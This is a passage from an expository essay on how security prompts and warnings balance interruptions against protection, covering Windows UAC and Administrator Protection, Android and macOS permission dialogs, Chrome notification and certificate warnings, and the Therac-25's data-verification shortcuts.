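One commenter disagreed and asked what the extra prompt would achieve. Installers usually ask for administrator rights anyway, the commenter argued, so a malicious installer that the user has approved has no need to turn UAC off. This is true of malware that already has those rights, but the testers were concerned about malware that had never asked for them.

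The testers also had the better argument about interruptions. Most people change the UAC level once or never, so they would hardly ever see the prompt. If it appeared when they had not touched the setting, the request would very likely be harmful, and they would have an obvious reason to refuse. The prompt would also protect all the other UAC prompts, since a program that could silently turn UAC off could avoid them.

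Microsoft gave way within a day of DeVaan's refusal. In Microsoft's *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* (2009), DeVaan and Steven Sinofsky, another Windows executive, announced two changes. The control panel for UAC would need administrator rights, and Windows would ask for confirmation before changing the UAC level. They compared the UAC setting to a password, which people can usually change only by entering the old one.

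Thurrott was only partly fair when he mocked Microsoft for pretending that it had planned the changes all along. DeVaan and Sinofsky said that work on the control panel had begun before the dispute, but they attributed the new confirmation to the testers' feedback. Computerwoche's *Microsoft caves in, will change Windows 7 UAC* also reported that user feedback had prompted the changes.

Complaints made UAC stricter here, only a few months after other complaints had led Microsoft to loosen it. Vista's users had objected to frequent prompts for tasks they had started themselves. The testers asked for a rare prompt for an action the user might not have started, and they could demonstrate the danger of leaving it out.

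Microsoft fixed only the problem that testers had complained about most. Another tester, Rafael Rivera, had listed Windows programs that could gain administrator rights without a prompt, and a blog post of 4 February warned that malware could exploit this. When the blog istartedsomething covered Microsoft's reversal in *microsoft changes windows 7 uac control* (2009), a reader asked how the new confirmation would prevent this second flaw. The confirmation would not prevent it, because Windows 7 kept silent elevation. Removing silent elevation would have brought back many of the prompts Microsoft had just removed.

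### Administrator Protection brings prompts back

Fifteen years later, Microsoft proposed to do so. In *Administrator protection on Windows 11*, Katharine Holdsworth (2024) announced a feature that ends silent elevation. Users have to approve every operation that needs administrator rights, including those by Windows' own components, and verify their identity with Windows Hello, a sign-in system that accepts a face, a fingerprint or a PIN.

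Administrator Protection also changes what happens after the user agrees. UAC's two tokens belong to the same account, so programs with ordinary rights share files and settings with programs that have administrator rights, and malware can use these to gain control. Administrator Protection runs approved programs under a separate, hidden account, using an administrator token that Windows creates on approval and destroys when the program closes. This gives an attacker fewer ways around the prompt, so the protection relies less on the prompt itself.

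Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) warned developers that users might see more prompts, and urged them to stop relying on silent elevation. Vista had put much the same pressure on software makers, but Microsoft's own components now face it too.

Whether more prompts will make people safer depends partly on how they respond. A fingerprint proves that the right person is present, but not that they have read the prompt. Adding prompts to elevations that used to be silent is an improvement even when the user is careless, because nobody could refuse those elevations before. But the extra prompts could also make people less careful with the others. The 2009 experiment gives a rough idea of how many extra interruptions to expect, although Windows and the programs that run on it have changed a great deal since then.

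More immediately, the separate account can break programs that expect a user's files and settings to be in one place. If someone saves a file from a program running with administrator rights, it goes into the hidden account's Documents folder instead of their own. Notepad loses the dark theme they chose when they open it as an administrator. Microsoft did not support running its own programming tool, Visual Studio, with administrator rights under the new feature.

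Before releasing Administrator Protection, Microsoft asked Google's researchers to look for weaknesses in it. One of them found nine ways to gain administrator rights silently. Microsoft fixed them all, some before the release and others afterwards. It released the feature in an optional Windows 11 update in October 2025, but had disabled it by 1 December. Google Project Zero attributed this to an application compatibility problem and thought the nine weaknesses were probably not involved. In a January 2026 note, Microsoft called it a reliability issue and promised to bring the feature back. Neither company blamed complaints about the number of prompts.

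The feature returned on 27 August 2026, when Microsoft began rolling it out gradually in an optional update. Pureinfotech's *KB5124008 (build 26200.9445) for Windows 11* (2026) reported that the regular September update also included it. The feature works on the home, professional, business and education editions of Windows 11, but it is off by default, as Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) confirms. In both 2024 and 2025, the company had said it aimed to turn the feature on by default "very soon".

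Microsoft has also withdrawn a stronger promise about Administrator Protection. Holdsworth had described it as a new security boundary and said that Microsoft would fix any security bugs people reported in it. The release notes for the August update, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998* (2026), state that the feature "is not classified as a formal security boundary", although it makes attacks harder. DeVaan had said much the same of UAC in 2009. Microsoft has less obligation to fix new ways around a prompt that is not a security boundary, which is why so many ways around UAC stayed open.

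In December 2026, Pixel Magazine's *Administrator Protection muda como o Windows trata contas de admin* still described Administrator Protection as an opt-in feature that makes more work for the user but closes a classic route for malware. Under the default UAC setting, Windows has elevated some of its own components without a prompt since 2009, and few people change that setting, according to Google Project Zero.

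## Remembering consent: permission dialogs for apps

Windows normally asks again each time a program from another company needs administrator rights. Phones and web browsers usually ask once and store the answer. Someone who lets a weather app read their location may never see the question again, although the app keeps reading their location for years. In the earlier formula, storing the answer spreads c, the effort of answering, over thousands of actions. But the detection rate is zero for any harm that begins after the user has said yes.

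Such harm can begin when a new owner buys the app and uses the location for something else, or when the user forgets that the app is on the phone. An "always allow" button makes the answer permanent. On Android, Google's phone system, one answer can also cover related permissions that the app did not request at the time.

### Android moves the question

Early versions of Android showed a list of permissions when someone installed an app. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha et al., 2012) investigated whether people noticed and understood this list. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and met 25 others in a coffee shop, where they asked each person to install a coupon app and talk through what they were doing. The participants did not know that the researchers studied security.

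In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the coffee shop, 4 of 24 participants (17%) looked at them, 10 did not look but knew about the permissions list, and 10 did not know it existed. The margin of error for such a small group is wide, from 5% to 37%, but the survey found nearly the same percentage using a different method. Three of the ten who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. About 90% of apps showed permission warnings, and one participant had stopped worrying about location access because so many of her apps requested it.

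Few people understood the permission list. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents answered all three of their questions about permissions correctly. A correct answer had to include every right option and no wrong ones, but 53% of answers included at least one right option. The layout also misled people. Permission to make phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card.

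The permission list still helped a minority. Five of the 25 coffee-shop participants could describe in detail a time when they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues thought such people could protect others by writing reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants read.

Android 6.0 moved permission requests to the moment when an app needs the permission. Google's *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions* (Lake, 2015) told developers that people would no longer have to accept a list of permissions before installing an app and could withdraw a permission at any time. The change also removed a check on updates. An update that needed new permissions previously had to wait until the user accepted them, but now it could install immediately and the app could ask later.

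People accept most of these later requests. *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) reports that 157 people approved 84% of requests over six weeks. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) covers about 36,000 decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries. Participants were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they had not expected. This suggests that many considered whether the request made sense, which is hard to do before using an app.

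Participants refused 15.4% of requests when the app gave no explanation and 7.1% when it gave one. The lower figure is an improvement only if the explanations are true. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps, which found that a significant share of explanations were wrong. Neither study included planted harmful requests, so neither provides a detection rate.

### How a yes spreads and expires

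Android sorts related permissions into groups, such as one for text messages. *Permissions on Android*, Google's guide for developers, explains that groups help minimise the number of dialogs. Once a user has granted one permission in a group, an update can add others from the same group without a prompt. For example, an app that reads text messages to pick up login codes could gain permission to send messages. A criminal who took over the app could then text premium-rate numbers.

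*Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) compared successive versions of 2.2 million apps released between 2013 and 2025. In 17% of the apps, a later version added a permission from a group the app already used. The researchers also installed test apps on phones running Android 16. In all nine permission groups, Android granted the added permission without a dialog or notice.

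The 17% are apps that could have gained a permission silently. The researchers compared what the apps requested, and did not observe whether users had granted the earlier permission. For nearly a quarter of these apps, the two versions came from different app stores, so some phones may never have updated from one to the other. The problem also seems to have become rarer. About 22,000 apps added permissions this way in 2016, compared with 500 to 2,700 a year from 2022 to 2024.

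A dialog for every added permission would mostly produce false alarms, because over 98% of the apps that added permissions were benign by the study's main measure. Google has instead narrowed some permission groups. In 2018 it moved call records out of the phone group, and it restricted which apps in its store could read call records or text messages. By 2020, silent additions involving call records or text messages had fallen by 80% from their 2017 level.

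Google has also limited how long permissions last. Android 11 introduced a feature that withdraws them if the user has not opened the app for a few months. *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices* (Visontay and Jiang, 2021) announced that Google would extend the feature from December 2021 to phones running versions as old as Android 6.0. The feature is on by default only for apps built for Android 11 or later, and an app that works mainly in the background can ask the user to exempt it.

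Google's rule inconveniences users very little, since they have stopped using the app and can grant the permission again if they return. It also resembles what people do themselves. *I do (not) need that Feature!* (Prange, Knierim and colleagues, 2024) monitored the phones of 132 people for two weeks and found that they mainly withdrew permissions from apps they rarely used, or permissions an app did not need for its main purpose. However, the study could not always distinguish people's own withdrawals from Android's automatic ones. The rule also does not cover an app that someone opens every day but that has changed since they granted the permission.

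### Apple's repeated question about screen recording

In 2024, Apple tried a fixed time limit on screen-recording permission in macOS Sequoia, and changed the prompts from weekly to monthly after complaints. Engadget's *macOS Sequoia may require weekly permissions for screen recording apps* found no way to grant permission permanently in the first test versions. heise online's *macOS 15* noted that Apple had once mocked Windows Vista's prompts in an advertisement.

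In the Apple developer forum thread *macOS Sequoia adds weekly permission prompt for screenshot and screen recording apps*, a user with six trusted recording apps asked for an "always allow" option. Weekly prompts would have required this user to respond 312 times a year. The sixth test version switched to monthly prompts, which would have reduced that to 72. TechRadar's *On macOS Sequoia you'll only have to deal with screen recording permission* reported that the new button read "Allow For One Month".

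With the longer interval, a trusted app that turned malicious at a random moment could record for about 15 days on average before the next prompt, compared with three and a half days under the weekly plan. But the user would not learn from the prompt that the app had changed, so they would have little more reason to refuse than they had the month before. TidBITS's *Apple Reduces Excessive Sequoia Permission Requests, Shifts to Monthly* called even the monthly prompts unnecessary and bad for security. That is persuasive for apps the owner chose and still uses, but less so if someone else, such as a controlling partner, set up the recording, because the prompt may then be the owner's first sign of it.

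Apple shipped the monthly interval in Sequoia 15.0 but relaxed it in version 15.1. According to iDownloadBlog's *macOS Sequoia 15.1 lessens the frequency of privacy prompts for screen recording*, users would see fewer prompts for recording apps they used regularly. This brought Apple close to Google's approach, in which regular use of an app keeps an earlier permission in effect.

### Quieting requests that nearly everyone refuses

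Websites need permission to send notifications, which can appear even when the user does not have the site open. Many ask as soon as someone arrives. Mozilla's *Reducing Notification Permission Prompt Spam in Firefox* (2019) reported that users of a test version of Firefox accepted fewer than 3% of these requests, compared with about 85% of requests to use the camera or microphone. In one month, the standard version of Firefox showed 1.45 billion notification prompts, of which users accepted 1.6%.

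Mozilla then tested a rule that let a site ask to send notifications only after the user had clicked or pressed a key on the page. In the experimental version of Firefox, users accepted 52% of first-time requests under this rule. The increase doesn't show that people had become keener on notifications, because the rule had filtered out most of the unwanted requests. Mozilla adopted the rule in Firefox 72. If a site asks too early, Firefox now shows only a small icon in the address bar, which the user can click to see the request.

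Google announced a similar change to its Chrome browser in January 2020. Chromium Blog's *Introducing quieter permission UI for notifications* (2020) described notification requests as a common complaint. *"Shhh...be quiet!" Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome* (Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues, 2021) reported that Chrome users were granting 10% of these requests on computers and 21% on Android. Google first tested several quiet designs, such as a crossed-out bell in the address bar, on every request a participant received. The share of requests granted fell by 79% to 98%, which suggests many people were missing requests they would have accepted.

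Google therefore used the quiet design only on sites that most visitors blocked and for people who had refused three requests in a row. In a trial with more than 40 million users, the average grant rate barely fell, from 10% to 9.8% on computers and from 20.1% to 19.1% on Android. The average refusal rate on Android dropped from 56.1% to 38.5%, mostly because more people could ignore the request.

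Chrome later replaced the three-refusals rule with a model that predicts whether the user will refuse. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) found that users granted only about 1% of the requests the model had quieted. That figure overstates the model's accuracy, because people cannot grant a request they have not noticed. In surveys of about 13,000 people whose browser had just quieted a request, 51% had not noticed it. Of those asked how likely they were to allow the request, a quarter said very or extremely likely. Of those asked how they would override the block, only 40% chose a useful first step. Even so, 84% of those asked about quieting in general found it at least moderately helpful.

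Whether quieting a permission dialog removes a check depends on what happens when the user does nothing. A website cannot send notifications until the user agrees, so a request that nobody notices has the same effect as a refusal. When Windows 7 stopped asking about some of its own components, they got administrator rights without the user's agreement. Microsoft's rule of thumb, to drop a question that people answer the same way 98% of the time, is therefore much safer when the usual answer is no.

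So quieting strengthens the protection against unwanted notifications, but some people miss notifications they would have liked. Quieting may also leave people with more attention for other prompts, though neither Chrome study measured that. Google keeps checking whether it has treated a site fairly. At the time of the 2020 trial, Chrome showed the full prompt to 30% of visitors to a site on its list, so that the site could get off the list if its visitors began to accept its requests.

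Google has since extended the idea. Agarwal and Sartori (2026) announced in *Lighter notification prompts on Android* that, from Chrome 155, the notification prompt on Android will no longer block the page. If the user ignores the prompt, it will time out without granting permission.

### Timing, duration and scope

Asking for permission at the moment of use gives people a reason for the request, but it also lets the app's maker choose when to ask. Firefox limits this a little by requiring a click before a site can ask to send notifications, though the site can still attach its request to an unrelated click.

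A fixed expiry date is simple, but it interrupts people about apps that have not changed. Chrome's newer rule for notifications depends on how a site behaves once it has permission. Agarwal explains in *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* that the browser withdraws permission from sites that send many notifications the user rarely opens. It then tells the user, who can restore the permission. The same rule would work badly for screen recording, because an app can do serious harm with a single recording.

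Broad permissions reduce the number of prompts but are hard to revoke in part. An Android 16 user can grant an app access to photos alone, and an update can then add access to videos without another prompt. Android's settings have only one switch for both, so the user cannot revoke access to videos without also revoking access to photos. A photo chooser avoids this problem because each choice covers only the pictures the user picks.

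Someone other than the user can widen a permission the user has granted. With Android's permission groups, an app's developer can do this through an update. Similar questions arise over the allow rules that let AI coding agents repeat an action without asking. Akanji and colleagues built an app that notifies the phone's owner each time a permission is added without asking. On one phone with 214 apps, it sent 23 notices in 96 days, or about one every four days. They have not yet studied how people respond to the notices. They also suggest that Android ask for consent again when an addition is risky enough, which would restore part of the check on updates that Google removed in 2015.

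## Cutting false alarms: browser certificate warnings

Google was making a warning in Chrome harder to get past at about the time it gave up Android's check on app updates. The warning appears when Chrome cannot verify a website's certificate. Nearly all of these warnings were false alarms, and most users clicked through them. Google kept the warning, redesigned it so that fewer people clicked through, and then worked on the causes of the false alarms. Since 2026, Chrome has also stopped users before they open public websites that have no encryption.

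### What a certificate proves

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, so nobody on the network between them can read or change it. Encryption doesn't help if the browser has connected to an impostor, so the site also has to present a certificate. To get one, the site's owner must show that they control its address to a certificate authority, an organisation whose signature browsers trust. The browser then checks the signature, the address and the expiry date. A valid certificate proves that the browser has reached the real example.com, but not that the people who run it are honest.

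A certificate check can fail because an attacker is intercepting the connection, but also because the site's owner forgot to renew the certificate or the user's clock is wrong. The browser usually can't tell which, so it warns the user and leaves the decision to them. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) puts the number of false alarms in Chrome at hundreds of millions a month.

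In 2009, Herley knew of no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone. Since then, Syrian users have seen warnings when their telecommunications ministry allegedly attacked connections to Facebook, and Chinese users have seen them during attacks on Google and the programming site GitHub. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) cites these cases and notes that a wrong decision could lead to prison for some people. The cases show that browsers can detect real attacks, but not how many people heeded the warnings.

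### From the laboratory to 25 million warnings

Early studies suggested that hardly anyone heeded certificate warnings. In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine and colleagues showed the warnings to 100 people who were looking up information on websites. In Firefox 2, which used a simple dialog box, 90% clicked through to their bank's site. Firefox 3 replaced the box with a full-page warning that took several clicks to get past, and 55% clicked through. On a university library's site, where they had less to lose, the figures were 95% and 60%.

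The Firefox 3 warning stopped more people, but some of them had not decided to stop. Several participants found it so complicated that they asked the researchers if they could use another browser. A browser maker that makes a warning stricter therefore risks losing users to a competitor, where the stricter warning can't protect them, but Mozilla kept the design.

People also behave differently in a laboratory. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, 80% of participants clicked through the warning in Firefox 3.5, but 46% of participants said they did so because they felt safe in the study or wanted to finish the task.

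Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, avoided this problem by recording what people did in their own browsers. They collected 25.4 million warnings from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share data. These included certificate warnings and warnings about sites that Google had listed for malware or phishing.

| Warning | Click-through rate in Firefox | Click-through rate in Chrome |
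|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The malware and phishing figures are much better evidence of attention than most approval rates. Google's list contained so few mistakes that almost every warning was true, so the share of people who turned back is close to the detection rate. That rate was about 93% for Firefox's malware warning and 77% for Chrome's. Chrome's rate may have been lower partly because of how it handled trusted sites that accidentally carried a malicious advertisement. Chrome blocked the whole page with a warning that visitors might not believe, while Firefox blocked only the advertisement and showed no warning.

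The certificate figures should be interpreted the opposite way, because almost all of those warnings were false alarms and the click-through rate mostly reflects people continuing to legitimate sites.

### Why Chrome users clicked through more often

The 37-point gap between the two certificate warnings still needed an explanation, because users of both browsers were visiting much the same websites. Akhawe and Felt considered five possible causes.

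Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks to get past and Chrome's took one. "Alice in Warningland" argues that the extra clicks probably didn't matter much. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took more clicks than Firefox's, yet more people got past them. About 85% of people who reached the last step of Firefox's certificate warning completed it, as though they had already made up their minds. In later research, Felt and colleagues report a slightly larger effect, with extra steps increasing the share of people who turn back by between 2% and 15%, depending on how complicated each step is.

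Firefox's warning also looked more alarming, with a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in the title. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* describes Google's trial of six alternative designs, which varied the imagery, number of steps and style across 130,754 warnings. Design differences accounted for between a third and a half of the gap between the two browsers. When Google briefly put a version of Firefox's warning into Chrome, 44% of people turned back, compared with about 30% before.

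Much of the remaining gap may have come from differences in what the two browsers counted. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site with a bad certificate but visits another such site nine times. Firefox would record one refusal and one click-through, a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome would record the same refusal and nine click-throughs, a rate of 90%.

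Chrome also gave users no way past the warning on some important sites, such as Google, PayPal and Twitter, and the study excluded those warnings. Such warnings made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings but only 1% of Firefox's. If people are especially careful on such sites, Firefox's rate included many careful decisions that Chrome's did not. Akhawe and Felt calculated that this could explain up to 15 points of the gap, on the extreme assumption that Chrome users would never have clicked through on those sites. They thought differences between the two browsers' users explained only a few points.

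Firefox's rate is also much less certain than Chrome's. It is based on 10,976 warnings shown to people testing pre-release versions of the browser, while Chrome's is based on 16.7 million.

Chrome users paid some attention to the warnings. They clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted certificate authority, the most common kind, but only 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates. They also dismissed the untrusted-authority warnings faster. These differences fit habituation, but people may also have learned that an untrusted authority was usually harmless on the sites they visited.

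### Chrome's redesign

Google wanted people to understand the warning or, failing that, to turn back. The old warning was titled "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and had a paragraph about certificates and operating systems below the title. The buttons for leaving and for proceeding looked equally inviting. Felt and colleagues replaced the text with two short sentences that told users their connection was not private and that attackers might be trying to steal things like passwords or credit card details. They made the button for leaving bright blue. To proceed, users had to click on "Advanced" and then on a plain grey link.

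In the summer of 2014, the researchers tested versions of the warning on people using pre-release copies of Chrome. They measured adherence, the share of warnings after which the user did not proceed. Adherence was 30.9% with the old warning, 32.1% with the new text in the old layout, and 58.3% with the new text and the new layout. Nearly all of the 27-percentage-point gain therefore came from the new layout's buttons and hidden link. A yellow background, which the researchers had expected to help, lowered adherence to 53.3%.

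Google released the new warning with Chrome 37 that August, and adherence among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% around the end of the year, after tens of millions more warnings. This suggests the gain didn't come from novelty, although most people saw no more than one certificate warning a month and so had little chance to get used to the new design.

The new text hardly improved understanding. The researchers collected 7,537 survey answers about the text of the old and new warnings and those of three other browsers. They asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might put malware on someone's computer or let a hacker read their email. The second is correct. With the new text 49.2% chose it, up from 37.7% with the old, but random guessing would have scored 50%. With either text, 18% correctly chose bank statements when asked what a hacker could see after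 someone ignored a warning on their bank's site. Most thought the hacker could see everything on the list, including the documents on the person's computer.

Microsoft's redesign of the UAC prompt had helped people explain the prompt, but there was no evidence that they refused more harmful requests. Google's users, by contrast, turned back at certificate warnings far more often but still did not know why.

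It is hard to say how much the redesign improved safety. Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings came from attacks, so they did not know whether people turned back more or less often during an attack. If one warning in 10,000 came from an attack, the redesign would have produced about 2,500 more refusals for every 10,000 warnings, and at most one would have stopped an attack. The rest would have kept people away from safe sites. That might still be worthwhile for a dissident whose messages could lead to an arrest, but not for someone renewing a library book.

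Akhawe and Felt report that some security experts think a warning should turn people away even when it is false, because losing visitors gives the owner of a badly configured site a reason to fix it. But this argument works only if the owner is at fault and can fix the problem, and Google found that this was often not the case.

### Finding the causes of false alarms

Chrome's warning page had a checkbox that let users report the error to Google. Acer and colleagues analysed 361 million of these reports from April 2016 to March 2017. Experts spent months manually diagnosing more than 2,000 reports, then wrote rules to sort the rest automatically.

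To find the cause of a certificate error, the researchers used Googlebot, the program that visits websites for Google's search engine. If Googlebot had encountered the same error on the site in the previous 30 days, the site was probably at fault. If Googlebot had visited the site without an error, the researchers looked for a problem on the user's computer or network. For an expired certificate, for example, they compared the user's clock with their own.

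The rules explained 62.8% of reports. About half of the explained errors came from mistakes by website owners, which earlier studies had concentrated on, and the other half came from users' computers and networks. On Windows, wrong clocks caused a third of all certificate errors. A computer whose clock is set to last month will reject a certificate issued last week. On Android, 36% of errors occurred because a site had sent only its own certificate, without the ones that link it to a trusted authority. Chrome would have downloaded the missing certificates on Windows or a Mac, but it did not on Android.

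Google could fix this in the browser without involving website owners. From Chrome 58, the Android version downloaded missing intermediate certificates too, and by August 2017 they caused only 3% of its certificate errors. The fix required no decisions from users and didn't drive visitors away from legitimate sites.

Google wrote a separate page for certificate errors caused by a wrong clock, which told the user to correct the time. People changed their clock before leaving this page in 53% of cases, compared with 3.9% for the ordinary certificate warning. At first Chrome recognised a wrong clock by comparing it with the date of its own software, which caught 68% of cases. Asking a Google server for the time raised this to 96%.

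Hotels and airports cause another kind of false alarm when they redirect people to a login page before letting them use the internet. The browser treats this as an intercepted connection, which in a sense it is. Chrome tries to detect such networks and prompt the user to log in, but when the researchers checked 100 of its detections by hand, 34 were wrong. They therefore collected a list of known login pages for Chrome to recognise.

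Each of these repairs could have helped attackers, who might disguise an attack as a harmless mistake to get a gentler message. Google prevented this on the clock page by giving users no way to proceed. Someone whose clock is wrong has to fix it, and someone under attack will find that fixing the clock doesn't help.

Acer and colleagues expected four repairs to replace about a quarter of Chrome's certificate warnings. One of the repairs was for sites that had a certificate for example.com but not for www.example.com. If the repairs replaced only false alarms, the share of real attacks among the remaining warnings would rise by a third, for instance from one in 10,000 to one in 7,500. Most warnings would still be false, but unlike silent elevation in Windows 7, the repairs did not reduce protection.

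Website owners had to fix the rest. Governments ran 65 of the 100 sites that caused the most errors, including some where people pay taxes. The researchers contacted three national governments, and the United States corrected several dozen sites. The researchers cite a survey of 755 web developers that helps explain why other sites were left uncorrected. A third had made a mistake, but two-thirds had deliberately left an invalid certificate in place, and some blamed the cost of a valid one.

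Cost is no longer much of a reason for a public website to lack a trusted certificate. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) describes getting one as free and easy. The share of pages that Chrome loaded over HTTPS rose from between 30% and 45% in 2015 to between 95% and 99% around 2020. Free certificates probably contributed to this rise, but browser warnings and pressure from Google were also growing in those years.

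### Letting websites remove the choice

People could not click through warnings on some important sites because those sites had told browsers to prevent it, using HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS). A site sends the HSTS instruction over a secure connection and states how long it lasts. During that period, the browser also changes any unencrypted link to the site into an encrypted one.

A browser can't follow a site's instruction before receiving it, so an attacker could still intercept someone's first visit. Chrome protects first visits to some sites with a built-in list. This list and pinning, a related feature that ties a site to particular certificates, produced the 20% of warnings that Chrome users could not bypass in 2013.

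A bad certificate doesn't always mean an attack, so a browser has little basis for blocking visitors outright on its own. HSTS lets the site's operator make that decision instead. A bank knows whether it keeps its certificates in order, and if it does, an error on its site probably signals trouble. If the bank forgets to renew a certificate, it locks out all its customers and bears the consequences of its own mistake. With an ordinary warning, much of the burden falls on visitors, who have to guess whether the error matters.

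A site cannot control its visitors' computers, though. When Google switched to newly issued certificates at short notice in September 2016, errors on Windows jumped because many computers' clocks were slow. On a site with HSTS, people with slow clocks cannot bypass the error, so they cannot reach the site until they find out what is wrong. The page that tells people to fix their clock is therefore even more useful there than on sites where they can dismiss the warning.

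### Warning before unencrypted sites

For years, browsers showed a full-page warning for a site with an expired certificate but opened plain HTTP sites normally, even though HTTP is unencrypted and anyone on the network can read and alter it. Site owners who switched to HTTPS and made a mistake got customer complaints that they would have avoided by staying on HTTP.

Chrome labelled unencrypted pages "Not Secure" beside the address, but people often overlook such labels. This one also appeared only after the browser had connected, when an attacker could already have interfered. Some unencrypted pages also redirect to a secure one so quickly that nobody would see the label. In *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain that when much of the web was still unencrypted, Google could not have used a stronger warning without spoiling the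 browser for its users. In 2015, asking before every unencrypted page would have interrupted more than half of all page loads.

In 2022, Google added an optional Chrome setting called "Always Use Secure Connections". When it is on, Chrome tries HTTPS first and, if the site doesn't support it, asks the user before connecting without encryption. In October 2025, Thompson and colleagues announced that Google would turn the setting on for everyone. The change would start in April 2026 with the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's stronger protection against dangerous sites, and reach everyone else that October with Chrome 154.

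Even with most of the web encrypted, asking every time would have interrupted about one page load in 50. To reduce these interruptions, Chrome does not ask again about sites the user visits regularly, and it does not ask at all about private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Private addresses were the largest source of unencrypted page loads. Excluding them raised the share of pages that used HTTPS from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows.

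Google then tried the setting on a small percentage of users. The median user saw less than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Meanwhile Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted traffic. Many used HTTP only to redirect people to a secure page, and could have changed this fairly easily but had never got round to it.

The warning shipped on schedule. Google released Chrome 154 for desktop computers on 22 September with the warning on by default, according to the Japanese software news site 窓の杜 (2026) in *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に*. On 21 October, Google announced that the warning had reached all users. Citing that announcement, Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, reported that nearly 95% of people on desktop computers see no warning in a given week and fewer than 1%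 see three or more. People on phones see the warning even less often. Microsoft's strictest UAC setting had interrupted people far more often. Users can still turn off Chrome's warning in the security settings (Oberoi, 2026, *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*).

These figures show that the warning is little trouble for most people, but they don't measure how well it works. Google has not reported how many people turn back or how many attacks the warning has stopped. A rare warning is more likely to get someone's attention, but the vast majority of unencrypted pages are probably harmless, so most of these warnings will be false alarms too.

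Chrome's rule for repeating warnings about unencrypted sites also leaves a gap. Once a user has approved a site, Chrome warns them again only if they haven't visited it for at least two weeks. But the danger depends on the network as much as on the site. Someone who approves a site at home and opens it the next day on a café's Wi-Fi gets no second warning, even though a stranger in the café could now alter the page.

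### Why browser makers could tighten the check

Google could make this check stricter because it had already made the warnings less frequent. It waited to warn about unencrypted sites until few public ones were left, and it tested how often the warning appeared before changing the default. Microsoft, by contrast, started with frequent UAC prompts in 2007 and relied on annoyed users to pressure software companies into changing their programs.

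Google could also measure false alarms easily. It had reports from millions of users and could use Googlebot to check any public website independently. Hospitals have no similarly easy way to test drug alerts. Google still doesn't know how many of its certificate warnings are real, because an attacker who controls the connection can block the report. But it could tell without that number that warnings caused by a slow clock were false alarms.

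Website owners had reason to cooperate, since a warning in Chrome could turn away a large share of their visitors and a free certificate would remove the warning. Chrome had more than two billion active users in 2017. A smaller browser would have had less influence and a greater risk of losing users like the participants who asked to switch browsers when Firefox 3 got in their way. Google says Chrome is the first browser to warn about unencrypted sites by default, and hopes others will follow.

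This pressure works only when someone can respond to it. Millions of home routers share the address 192.168.0.1, so it has no single owner to whom a certificate authority could issue a certificate. A warning there would interrupt people, and nobody would have a practical way to fix the cause. The risk is also lower because an attacker would have to be on the same local network. Google left the warning off by default for addresses like this one.

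## Losing the independence of a second check: the Therac-25 and two-person rules

A certificate warning leaves the decision to one person. For actions with larger consequences, designers often add a second check, such as another person's approval, a separate piece of hardware or a second entry of the same data. A two-person rule requires a second person to agree independently before an action takes effect.

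Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors. If they are independent, the second misses 10% of the errors that got past the first, so only 1% get past both. If the second checker copies the first one's answer, 10% get past both, the same as with a single check. A second checker who copies half the time lets through 5.5%, more than five times as many as an independent one. Two careful people who don't copy each other can still miss the same error, because they have the same wrong information or because the error is hard for anyone to see.

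Even an independent second check often costs more than it saves. In the earlier invented example, one action in 2,000 is harmful, each harmful action causes a $2,000 loss, and each review costs $0.25. A first reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions prevents an average loss of $0.90 per action. An equally good, independent second reviewer prevents only another $0.09, so the second review pays for itself only if a harmful action costs more than about $5,600. A second reviewer who copies the first one's decision never saves any money. Two-person rules therefore make most sense for rare actions that could do great damage.

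### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), that could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. The operator set the size of the treatment area, the angle of the beam and other settings by hand in the treatment room, then typed the prescription and the same settings into a console outside. The computer compared the typed values with the ones set by hand and allowed treatment only if they matched.

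According to *The Operator Interface*, a description of this console, operators complained that entering the treatment plan took too long. Before AECL installed the first machine, it changed the software so that operators could copy the treatment data with the return key instead of typing it again. A quick series of presses then completed the form. For each copied value, the computer was in effect comparing a number with itself, but the console still displayed "verified". If an operator had set the wrong angle by hand, typing the right one from the prescription would have revealed the mistake, but copying the existing value could not.

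Another convenience made it easy to continue after a fault. The Therac-25 suspended treatment after a serious fault, and the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a fault classed as minor, it only paused, and the operator could press P to proceed with the same settings up to five times before the machine required a reset.

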